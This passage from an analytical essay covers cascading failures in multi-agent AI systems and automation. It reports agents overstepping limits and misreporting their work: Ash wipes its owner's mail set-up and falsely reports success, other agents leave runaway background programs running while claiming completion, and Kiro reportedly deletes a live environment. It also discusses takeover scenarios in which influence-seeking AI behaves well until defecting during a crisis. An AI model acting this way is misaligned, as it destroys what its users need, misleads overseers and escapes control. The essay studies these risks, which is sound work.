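Yu and colleagues then tried to use the behaviour of individual agents to predict the damage. For each agent, they estimated what share of a change in its input appears in its output. Their model multiplies these shares along each path through the system and adds the results. If every agent passes on 60% of an error, a sequence of three agents passes on 0.6³, or 22%. If there are instead two agents side by side in the middle, and the last agent adds up their messages, there are two such paths and the total is 43%.

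In matrix form, the sum over paths is

I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

where W holds the share of an error that passes along each connection and L is the length of the longest path. This resembles the series 1 + λ + λ² + … for a branching process, except that it stops, because a workflow has a last step. An error in such a system can do a lot of damage but can't keep spreading forever, unless the agents can call each other again without limit.

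The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured outcomes, compared with 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final effect from the planted error without using information about the agents in between. A rank correlation measures only whether the conditions are in the right order. The method predicted the size of the effects only slightly better than regression did, with an average error of 0.22–0.24 against 0.25–0.26. An engineer could use the method to choose the less fragile of two designs, but not to estimate how badly either would fail.

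The 0.84 also depends on a language model that scored how far each answer had changed. Yu and colleagues compared its scores with those of two stronger models and found good agreement on factual errors and weaker agreement on hallucinations. But they say this comparison doesn't validate the older measurements used for the prediction results.

In another test, the researchers disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the changes in all the agents' outputs. Their method succeeded 77% of the time, while picking the agent whose output had changed most succeeded only 43% of the time. An error is often most visible in a different agent from the one where it began, which makes it easy to repair the wrong agent.

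### Why multi-agent systems fail

The best-known study of the causes is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues. They read records of runs from seven popular frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from the specification of the task or the agents' roles, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from missing or poor verification. These percentages are shares of the failures and don't measure how often the systems fail.

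Cemri and colleagues studied models of the GPT-4o generation, which are now far behind the best. Some of the failures they recorded, such as an agent losing track of its instructions, have probably become much rarer. They anticipated this objection and argued, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models will not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. Yu and colleagues' results partly fit this view. Their largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement but still lost 21–33 points when all its copies received the same error, although its higher accuracy also left more room for a drop.

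Newer studies of failures don't compare them with successes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication breakdowns, but only in multi-round conversations that ended in a wrong answer. The same breakdowns might be common in conversations that ended well. Accident reports have the same weakness as evidence for drift.

### Agents with real tools

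In these experiments, a wrong answer had no consequences outside the test. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents e-mail accounts, a chat server, permanent memory and wide control over their own virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

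One researcher asked Ash, an AI agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the e-mail that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail. The researcher kept pressing, and Ash proposed resetting the whole account as a last resort, which she approved twice. Ash then wiped its own mail set-up, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the e-mail was still in the mailbox at the provider.

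Keeping a confidence and doing what people ask are both reasonable goals. A person in Ash's position might have suggested changing the password. Ash destroyed something its owner needed and still did not achieve the aim, but its false report is the more serious problem for a multi-agent system. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported success when the state of the machine showed otherwise. Another agent that received such a report would start from a false premise.

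Something similar happened the next day, without anyone intending it. Ash posted its own version of events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of offenders for deleting a password without authorisation, although the password's owner had asked for it to be deleted.

In another case, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and add a question each time. They continued for at least nine days. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and cost very little. More worryingly, agents also responded to routine requests by starting background programs that had no condition for stopping, and then reported that the task was complete. Similar problems occur outside the laboratory. *Silent Failure* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in real deployments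 that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

Agents passed both bad instructions and good advice to each other. An agent named Ash adopted a set of rules that an outsider could secretly edit, followed the altered rules, and shared them with another agent without being asked. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a stricter policy. An agent also refused repeated requests to broadcast a disguised malicious message to others.

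Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause trouble, the software was an early version, and the agents seldom took the initiative. The study's strength is that it reproduces many of the conversations at length, so readers can see that a person pushed for the deletion and approved it. Companies seldom publish that much about their own incidents.

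### The Kiro incident

In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted and recreated a live environment, which interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported the case in February 2026, citing unnamed people who knew about it. They said that engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, and that it had chosen deletion as the best way to do what the engineers wanted.

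Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. Misconfigured access controls had given an engineer broader permissions than intended, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, and that the interruption affected one service in one region.

These accounts are compatible, since the agent planned the deletion and the access settings allowed it. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the interruption whatever the agent proposed. But its comparison with other tools is weaker, because most developer tools carry out a change that an engineer has chosen, while an agent also chooses the change.

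Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a common and sensible way to repair a test system, because nobody depends on it and the new copy starts clean. The method becomes harmful when customers are using the system. If the reports are right, the design wrongly assumed that either the agent's permissions or a person's approval would keep this method away from live systems. There is no detailed public record of Kiro's instructions and actions, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the agent had the information to distinguish a test system from a live one. The incident also wasn't much of a cascade, since no account describes a second system failing because of the first.

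### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several American institutions and companies had serious computer failures within about a week. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) lists outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase, and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) adds Microsoft's Outlook and Teams, Apple's App Store and Apple Pay, and United Airlines. The FAA's ground stop happened in the same week.

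One explanation was that AI had caused some of these failures indirectly. AI models had become very good at finding security flaws in old software. Attackers could use similar models to find the same flaws, so organisations hurried to install *patches*, small software changes that fix such flaws. In October, PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026) had reported that the bank had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models had found.

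The *Washington Sun*, citing three anonymous sources, reported that bank executives and NSA officials had privately told Congress that the patches were to blame. One source, a congressional official, said organisations were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for".

In public, officials emphasised other points. *Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who saw "no evidence, and no reason to believe at all" that the incidents were linked. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no signs of a coordinated cyberattack. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told reporters that new technology had overwhelmed the very old computer systems beneath it, which is at least close to the explanation about patches.

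On 18 November, Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated the *Sun*'s main claim misleading because the public explanations of the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. Crosscheck considered it unproven that AI-driven patching had caused the whole wave of outages. Six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on the record that he attributed the recent banking glitches to real-time security patching prompted by AI, and he assured customers that their money was safe, according to Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026).

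### How strong the evidence is

Many articles repeated the explanation about patches, but most trace back to the same report in the *Washington Sun*. Tangermann, Ibbetson, and *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) all cite it, so they count as one source. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner separately told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. But Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his staff may have learned this from the same private conversations.

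Moynihan's statement is better evidence, because he runs one of the banks and could ask his own engineers. But he had a motive to prefer this explanation, since a bank that fails while strengthening its defences looks better than one that fails through neglect. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also blamed a "deluge of patches" for some of the outages, but his company sells protection against the threat that made the patches urgent.

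None of these accounts identifies a particular patch, the system it broke or the order of events, the kind of detail AWS gave after its 2025 outage. Rushed patches are therefore a fairly credible explanation for Bank of America, a plausible but contested one for JPMorgan and the NSA, and little more than a guess for Microsoft, Apple and United Airlines. For the FAA, the evidence points to the replacement of old cables. The safest reading is probably that of VandeHei and Allen, who describe rushed patches as only one of several causes.

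Rubio and Moynihan could both be right. If several banks each broke their own systems with patches, the incidents were not linked in the sense that no failure passed from one bank to another. But they would still have had a common cause, the sudden increase in newly discovered flaws.

### Patching faster than anyone can test

If the explanation is right, the outages are a clear example of a reasonable goal causing failures when conditions changed. Closing known security flaws quickly is sound advice, but it depends on flaws turning up slowly enough for staff to test each patch before installing it. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI now finds flaws at machine speed while testing remains "stuck at human speed".

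Suppose a bank can test 50 patches a month. A tested patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, and an untested patch has a 1 in 100 chance.

| Patches installed in a month | Of which tested | Chance of at least one outage | Pairs of patches that might conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 1,225 |
| 500 | 50 | 99% | 124,750 |
| 500 | 500 | 39% | 124,750 |

With ten times as many patches, the bank goes from an outage every year or two to several a month. Testing all of them helps a great deal, but the risk is still much higher than before. The outage figures also leave out conflicts between patches, which testers won't find if they examine each patch separately. As with the parts in Perrow's nuclear plant, the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of patches. Amit Shah, the founder of the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person who approves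 a patch has a similar blind spot, because they see the AI's recommendation but not the other systems that the patch affects.

Hurrying may still have been the right decision. Suppose that waiting a month to test a patch gives attackers a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the flaw, and that a successful attack costs as much as 20 outages. For the 450 patches that the bank can't test in time, installing them at once leads to 4.5 outages on average. Waiting leads to 0.45 outages and 0.45 successful attacks, which together cost as much as about 9.5 outages. Installing the patches at once makes an outage nearly certain but roughly halves the expected cost. In that case the goal is still sound, and the outages result from pursuing it in worse conditions.

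Outages caused by patching harm the public more when many banks patch in the same week. If one bank is down, its customers can often pay with a card from another, but many can't if three large banks are down at once. A bank that considers only its own losses ignores this added harm, and will therefore patch somewhat faster than is best for everyone.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He compared the disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is better than letting the bridge collapse. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then decline as organisations fix the underlying problems. If he is right, patching quickly will become safe again once testers can keep up.

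## Could a cascade of automation failures be beyond recovery?

Spain had electricity again within 16 hours of the 2025 blackout, and AWS repaired most of its services within a day of an outage. Engineers could do this because they understood the systems that had failed and could rely on others that still worked. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (March 2019) that these conditions may not last. He described a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems go wrong together as each pushes others outside the conditions they were trained for. He warned that people might never regain control if AI was doing enough of the world's work by then.

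### A slow loss of control

Christiano's argument has two parts, and the first doesn't involve a cascade. It starts from the idea that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure than for goals that aren't. A campaign can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error helps Bob much less in deciding whether Alice would be good for society, because nobody gets a quick, clear result to learn from. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals. For example, a police force could become very good at lowering reported crime without preventing any more crime.

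At first, people notice when a measure stops matching what they want, and they improve it or forbid the worst abuses. Christiano expects this to stop working once the world is too complex for people to follow. People will then need automated systems to find and correct the problems, and those systems also learn from measurable results. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They may really be getting richer, experts may disagree, and any country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

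In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations already optimise what is easy to measure, and asked why AI would make this worse. Christiano answered that he was describing today's machine learning, which mostly tries things and does more of what works, not a necessary feature of AI. Rohin Shah expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, which would help them keep up. That seems a real possibility, though an AI adviser that learns from whether its users *feel* better informed would have the same fault as the police force.

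### A sudden breakdown

In the second part, some of the systems seek influence for its own sake, and Christiano's use of "influence" covers control of armies as well as persuasion. Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence would also score well, because performing well would lead to its wider use. Testers who reward systems for seeming harmless may only be selecting for the ability to seem harmless.

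Christiano thought it "very plausible" that training would produce such systems by default. But he noted that training changes policies gradually, so it might settle on one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is clever enough to benefit from pretending.

The cascade begins when a few automated systems respond badly to a local shock. This creates a distribution shift for the systems around them, causing more to fail. Frightened people make mistakes too, so the disturbance grows as it spreads. But Christiano wrote in the comments that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

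### Five premises

The argument for an unrecoverable cascade needs five things to be true:

1. Society comes to depend on automated systems for essential work.
2. These systems tend to fail together.
3. People fix small failures as they appear, without removing the cause.
4. A large shock arrives.
5. People can't run essential services without the systems, or restore the systems in time.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Nobody has good estimates for any of these probabilities, but a person can find every premise fairly likely and still doubt the conclusion.

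Dependence on automated systems is the best-supported reason to think a cascade could be beyond recovery. Woods (2025), a specialist in resilience engineering, cited the AWS outage as an example of one breakdown disabling many seemingly unrelated services, and noted that Azure and Cloudflare also had outages within about a month. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, imagined a later stage in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A listener remarked that losing the power grid would already kill a large fraction of humanity, which Christiano found plausible. But the grid is also the best counterexample, because societies have depended on electricity for generations and blackouts end. Dependence becomes dangerous when there is no substitute and no quick repair. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026),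 in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may be legally entitled to switch a system off but unable to do without it. They add that independent backups and staff who keep their skills can prevent this.

According to Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness*, there is also good evidence that AI models share mistakes, which people can take for genuine agreement. However, the evidence mostly concerns particular questions. The simulated traders that all fell for one fake press release reacted differently to another false report. A correlated automation failure would require much more than a shared wrong answer, because systems that do very different jobs in power, transport, finance and policing would have to go wrong in the same period.

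Patching can hide a problem. Suppose one underlying flaw can cause 100 kinds of failure, 90 in ordinary use and ten only in a crisis. If engineers fix each failure as it appears, incidents fall towards zero while all ten crisis failures remain possible. Christiano concluded from this pattern that the better people are at stopping small failures, the less likely they are to see a medium-sized one that persuades them to pay for a deeper remedy. In 2023 he explained that training has a similar weakness. A system that gets a low score for bad behaviour may learn to behave well, or it may learn to keep people from noticing the bad behaviour, and either would raise its score.

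But investigators sometimes look past the immediate fault. The Ariane 5 board identified the number that overflowed and also criticised an assumption that ran through the whole programme. People will also get medium-sized warnings if Donald Hobson, another commenter, is right. He expected automated systems to cause several public outcries before they learned to misbehave unnoticed, and thought the resulting mistrust would slow their use.

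A large shock is close to certain over a long enough period. Christiano mentioned war, natural disaster and a serious cyberattack, and expected the breakdown to come during such a shock because that is when recovery would first be impossible. Suppose shocks of size *s* or greater occur on average once every *s* years. A society that can recover from anything below 100 meets a shock it can't recover from about once every 100 years. If growing dependence on automation lowers that limit to 20, it meets one about every 20 years, even though shocks are no more frequent than before. One objection is that human civilisation has never been permanently lost, despite many terrible shocks. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this but warn that it guarantees nothing about future disasters.

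The claim that people couldn't cope without the systems matters most and has the least evidence. Taking over from a machine is hard even for trained operators, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. Christiano thought unaided humans could withstand such a failure only after a large and probably expensive effort to rely less on fragile machines. But people would be unaided only if nearly every system failed. Even then, they would need only to keep enough people fed and organised to rebuild, not to run a modern economy at its former level. In 2023 Christiano said that if all deep-learning systems turned against humanity at once, "we'd probably be OK". Companies have since given AI agents much more access to live systems, so his answer may be out of date.

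### Breakdown by accident or by choice

The five premises could hold whether or not any AI system seeks influence. The difference lies in why people would be unable to recover.

Suppose first that no system has harm as a goal. Each pursues a reasonable one, but in unusual conditions their combined actions make things worse. If food or medicine ran out before engineers restored supplies, a great many people could die. But the failed systems wouldn't resist repair. Engineers could switch them off and bring them back a few at a time, much as they did with AWS's overloaded lease manager. Recovery would be impossible only if the disaster destroyed the people, knowledge and equipment needed for the repair, and Christiano gives no argument that it would.

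His argument for permanence applies to systems that do seek influence. He wrote that the key difference from a normal accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them. These systems behave well as long as that is the best way to gain influence. Once a breakdown would be irreversible, they prioritise controlling what is left. They can therefore fail together without sharing a bug, because the same news gives them all the same reason to stop behaving well.

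For example, a system might have influence worth 10 while it cooperates. If it turns on people during a crisis and they can't recover, it ends up with 30, but if they do recover, it loses everything. So it gains on average by turning if the chance that people can't recover is above 10/30, or one third. In quiet times that chance might be one in ten. If a serious shock raised it to one half, every system of this kind would turn at about the same time, even if they never communicated. Each system that turns also makes recovery harder, which gives others more reason to follow, much as in Watts's threshold model.

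Christiano also described a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. The leaders' response then runs into the same problem.

Commenters found weak points in the idea that systems would wait for the right moment to act. One commenter, niplav, argued that each system would have a reason to act before its rivals, and that early attempts would alert people. Jan Kulveit suggested that seeking influence may take more computation than doing the task, so training that penalises wasted computation might partly suppress it. Christiano said in 2023 that if such problems are real, clear experimental evidence will probably come first. This is more hopeful than his 2019 remark about missing warnings, but the two are compatible because researchers can provoke failures in the laboratory before engineers see them in use.

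### Who has the most to lose

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police each other and strengthen the safeguards. In the example above, a system that already had influence worth 25 would turn only if the chance of failed recovery exceeded 25/30, or 83%. Ngo compared these systems to world leaders. Humanity might be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely.

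Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, replied that a catastrophe might still be a faster or surer way to gain influence. A system might expect people to take back the power they had lost, or see a chance to seize their resources in the confusion. It might also expect them to hand over more power in the hope that AI could deal with the crisis. His precedent was China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders took power for themselves without much coordination. He thought most of today's leaders refrain from this because they see nothing to gain.

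The Chinese case is good evidence that many powerful actors can defect in the same period without a common plan. It gives little support to the idea that the result lasts, because the era ended after about a dozen years. AI systems might keep power longer than warlords, who grow old and depend on soldiers who can desert, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Ngo answered that the key issue was whether the systems that would benefit could work together against those that wouldn't. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai expected AI systems to reach that point sooner or later if alignment stayed unsolved. He added that they might also leave people alone because they expected to control nearly everything eventually, which he considered almost as bad. Ngo's remaining doubt was mostly about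 whether things would go badly in this particular way. His point about large systems is good, but many small ones could still start a crisis if the large ones were slow to respond.

### Whether a middle state can last

Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, doubted that a long period of partial control could exist. If AI systems are fairly well aligned, he argued, people will immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and to reverse harms such as social networks that manipulate users into clicking. If people have lost the power to do that, they will keep losing control until almost none is left. He could imagine an exception, such as AI taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control.

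A short middle period would make a cascade less likely. If there is a 2% chance each year of a shock large enough to start one, the chance is about 45% over 30 years but only 4% over two. Christiano partly agreed, accepting that his account of the slow decline was misleading in this respect and that a takeover might follow it within roughly a year. Another commenter, SoerenMind, objected to Shulman's most hopeful scenario because systems that are only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The plan works best if people can check the solutions, but in that case the problem was less severe to begin with.

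### Losing control without a breakdown

Later writers kept Christiano's worry about control but mostly dropped the cascade. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single company or AI system is the main cause. In one, the "Production Web", software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Firms that automate do better than the rest and begin to trade mostly with each other. For a long time they supply people with plentiful cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Production then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

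Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition keeps pushing towards automation, no matter who takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group keeps going and that person hurries to catch up. So correcting one company's AI would not be enough. But an AI that really served its company's owners wouldn't use up their air, however fierce the competition. Besides competition, the story seems to require either badly aligned systems or owners who can't act together.

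The machines in the Production Web never stop working, so it does not describe a cascade of failures. Only Critch's "Flash War" does. In that scenario, two hostile countries let their warning systems retaliate automatically, and one malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people read the alarms but have orders to retaliate, and the result is the same. At Volk Field in 1962, an officer in a car stopped a similar sequence of events.

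*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms have to care what people want. States need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the security forces, firms and states have less reason to serve people. The closest existing example is a state that lives on oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a system that seeks power.

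Each loss can also make the others worse. A government that used to depend on people's taxes might support them after they lose their jobs to AI, but it would then have economic power over them. This positive feedback between institutions could count as a very slow cascade in the wide sense that includes harmful reactions, but it has no initial shock, and every institution may seem to work efficiently throughout.

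The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account lies between these. As Kulveit and colleagues describe it, many smaller harms wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in almost the same way. But in its worked example, people lose their jobs to AI until they can't afford to survive, without any triggering event.

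| Account | What goes wrong | Role of a cascade | Why people can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's slow decline | Systems optimise measurable proxies | None | People can no longer understand or correct the problem |
| Christiano's sudden breakdown | A shock pushes systems outside their training conditions | Central | Influence-seeking systems remain |
| Critch's Production Web | Competition rewards full automation | None | People depend on factories they can't stop |
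| Critch's Flash War | Warning systems set off retaliation | Central and very fast | Nobody survives |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulation | Smaller harms weaken society | The last step, after a trigger | Society has lost its resilience |
| Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | None as a trigger, though institutions make each other worse | People have no influence left |

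Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group count only the feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that people who see their jobs and rights disappearing will organise, vote and fight back, as they often have over new technology. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, but it is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Resistance also affects Christiano's argument, because it could slow the growth of society's dependence on AI, while a violent conflict over AI could be the shock that starts a cascade.

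### Naming what would have to go wrong

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a test for stories of this kind. Anyone who claims that one action could set off a large-scale failure should name the action, how the failure would spread and the barriers that would have to fail. Anyone who claims extinction or permanent collapse also has to explain why survivors could never recover, and evidence for one step doesn't count as evidence for the next. The table applies the test to Christiano's story and, for comparison, to a real cascade.

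| Question | Christiano's breakdown | The AWS outage of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | A war, disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems misbehave | A slow program replaces a new address plan with an old one, and a clean-up deletes it |
| How does it spread? | Each failure makes conditions stranger for other systems | Servers lose their leases, renewals overload the manager, and a backlog then delays network settings |
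| Which barriers fail? | Human control and automated monitors | A single check of the plan's age, three copies of the program, and health checks |
| Why is it permanent? | People can't remove the influence-seeking systems | It wasn't |

Christiano's story answers the last question best and is vague about the others. Ngo made a similar complaint when he returned to the essay, writing that its description of the cascade doesn't distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. He asked whether AI would have to control armies or basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He came away less confident in the scenario.

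The test also separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it is permanent. If an AI-caused catastrophe has a 10% chance, and people would avoid permanent loss in 95% of cases, the chance of permanent loss by this route is 0.5%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the 95% can be misleading on its own. Suppose better safeguards prevent half of the recoverable catastrophes and a tenth of the permanent ones. The recoverable share of the remaining catastrophes drops to about 91%, but the chance of permanent loss also drops, to 0.45%. The gradual routes need a separate estimate, because people could permanently lose control without any catastrophe.

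Christiano expected readers to ask for details, and wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. He is right that a general kind of disaster is always more probable than one exact version of it, but an argument that leaves out the details has to explain why many different versions would end the same way. Influence-seeking systems would be one explanation, because they could take advantage of a breakdown wherever it began. If AI systems don't seek influence, whether people could recover depends on exactly what breaks, how fast the failure spreads, and whether enough people are left who know how to repair it.

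## What stops a cascade, and how safeguards can spread one

Engineers can stop a cascade by making each failure cause fewer others, slowing the cascade down, cutting the paths it spreads along, removing a flaw that several parts share, or repairing parts faster than they fail. The table lists the usual safeguards and what each one changes. Most of them are themselves automatic rules with reasonable goals, and they also depend on design assumptions. When those assumptions are false, a safeguard can spread a failure further than it would have spread on its own.

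| Means | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Spare capacity | How many further failures each failure causes |
| Limits on rate and size | How much harm one part can do before anyone notices |
| Automatic halts | How fast a disturbance passes on |
| Compartments | Which parts a failure can reach |
| Diverse designs | Whether parts share a flaw |
| Staged release and rollback | How many parts receive a flaw, and for how long |
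| Takeover by people | How long the cascade lasts |

### The relays of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines. Its alarm software had failed that afternoon, and FirstEnergy's operators didn't know. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees and shut off, and their load moved to other lines. At 4:05:57 p.m., a relay disconnected a fourth line, Sammis–Star, although it had no fault.

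A relay disconnects a line when its measurements suggest a short circuit. The one that disconnected Sammis–Star was a zone 3 relay, a backup in case the equipment on a neighbouring line fails to clear a fault there. It divides voltage by current and trips when the result is low, as it is during a short circuit. If a relay is set to trip below 100 ohms, a line at 200 kilovolts and 1,000 amperes stays connected, because the result is 200 ohms. If the voltage then sags to 180 kilovolts and the current doubles, the result is 90 ohms, and the relay disconnects the line even though it has no fault.

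A protective relay can trip a power line when the line's ratio of voltage to current falls below a set level. This works as long as only faults bring the ratio that low. But when one line trips, its load moves to others, which lowers their ratios too. The task force that investigated the 2003 North American blackout found that zone 3 relays, and others set to reach as far, tripped one overloaded line after another across Ohio and Michigan. It called these relays a common mode of failure that sped up the spread. After the Sammis–Star line tripped, the cascade took about seven minutes, too little time for operators to contain it.

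Utilities still needed the relays, because switching a line back on is much faster than rebuilding one that has burnt out. A later North American standard kept the relays but generally requires utilities to set them to tolerate loads well above a line's emergency rating.

The task force thought that deliberately cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have stopped the cascade. The blackout cut off about 41 times as much. But FirstEnergy's operators didn't know how close they were to the limit because they had no working alarms.

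Separation also helped. Quebec kept its power because it exchanges electricity with its neighbours through direct-current links, which don't pass on disturbances the way ordinary lines do. Most of New England broke away from the failing grid and kept running, but other sections that broke away went dark, because an isolated section can keep running only if it balances its own supply and demand. In a 2012 model of linked networks, Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht found that a few links made large cascades rarer, since each network could take some of the other's load, but too many made them more common.

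### Spare capacity and limits

Spare capacity is the most direct remedy for overloads, though operators under pressure to cut costs tend to use it up. It doesn't help when the spares have the same flaw as the rest of the system. For example, extra Windows computers would not have protected an airline from CrowdStrike's faulty update, because they would have crashed too.

A limit on the rate or size of actions reduces the damage from faults that nobody foresaw, as a cap on total exposure would have done at Knight Capital. But designers also have to choose what happens at the limit. On 18 November 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, grew past a limit of 200 entries. The limit was meant to control memory use, and it seemed high enough because the file normally had about 60 entries. The program that read the file stopped with an error, and many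 websites were unavailable for about three hours. If the program had kept using the last valid file, the limit would have contained the fault.

### Halting a market

Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too far. US exchanges adopted these *circuit breakers* after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous close halts share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The halts are meant to give buyers time to arrive and to interrupt programs that sell because others are selling.

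The 7% breaker tripped four times in eight trading days in March 2020, once a second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that prices became steadier after each reopening and that every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes. It also found no sign of a *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell for fear of being unable to sell during a halt, and so trigger the halt. After one halt the index was down as much as 12.18% on the day, but it never reached the 13% trigger.

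This is decent evidence that the halts did little harm, and weaker evidence that they helped. Volatility often subsides after a shock anyway, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without a halt. The exchanges were also reviewing their own rules, with advice from large trading firms. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

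*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) is less favourable to trading halts. In its model, investors are less willing to hold shares through a halt because they can't sell if bad news arrives. As a halt gets closer, some sell early, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer still. In E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020, volatility and volume rose as the market approached the trigger. This broadly fits the model, though some of that rise would probably occur on any very bad day, even without a breaker. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

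China is the clearest case of a breaker that seems to have made things worse. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33. On 7 January it hit them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so trading lasted only about 13 minutes. Regulators suspended the breakers from 8 January.

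Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a trigger for the circuit breakers, which lasted just four trading days. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of waiting orders didn't grow to match. In a comparison period without breakers, distance from the same levels made no significant difference. Ordinary volatility didn't rise near the trigger, so the magnet effect appeared only in the jumps.

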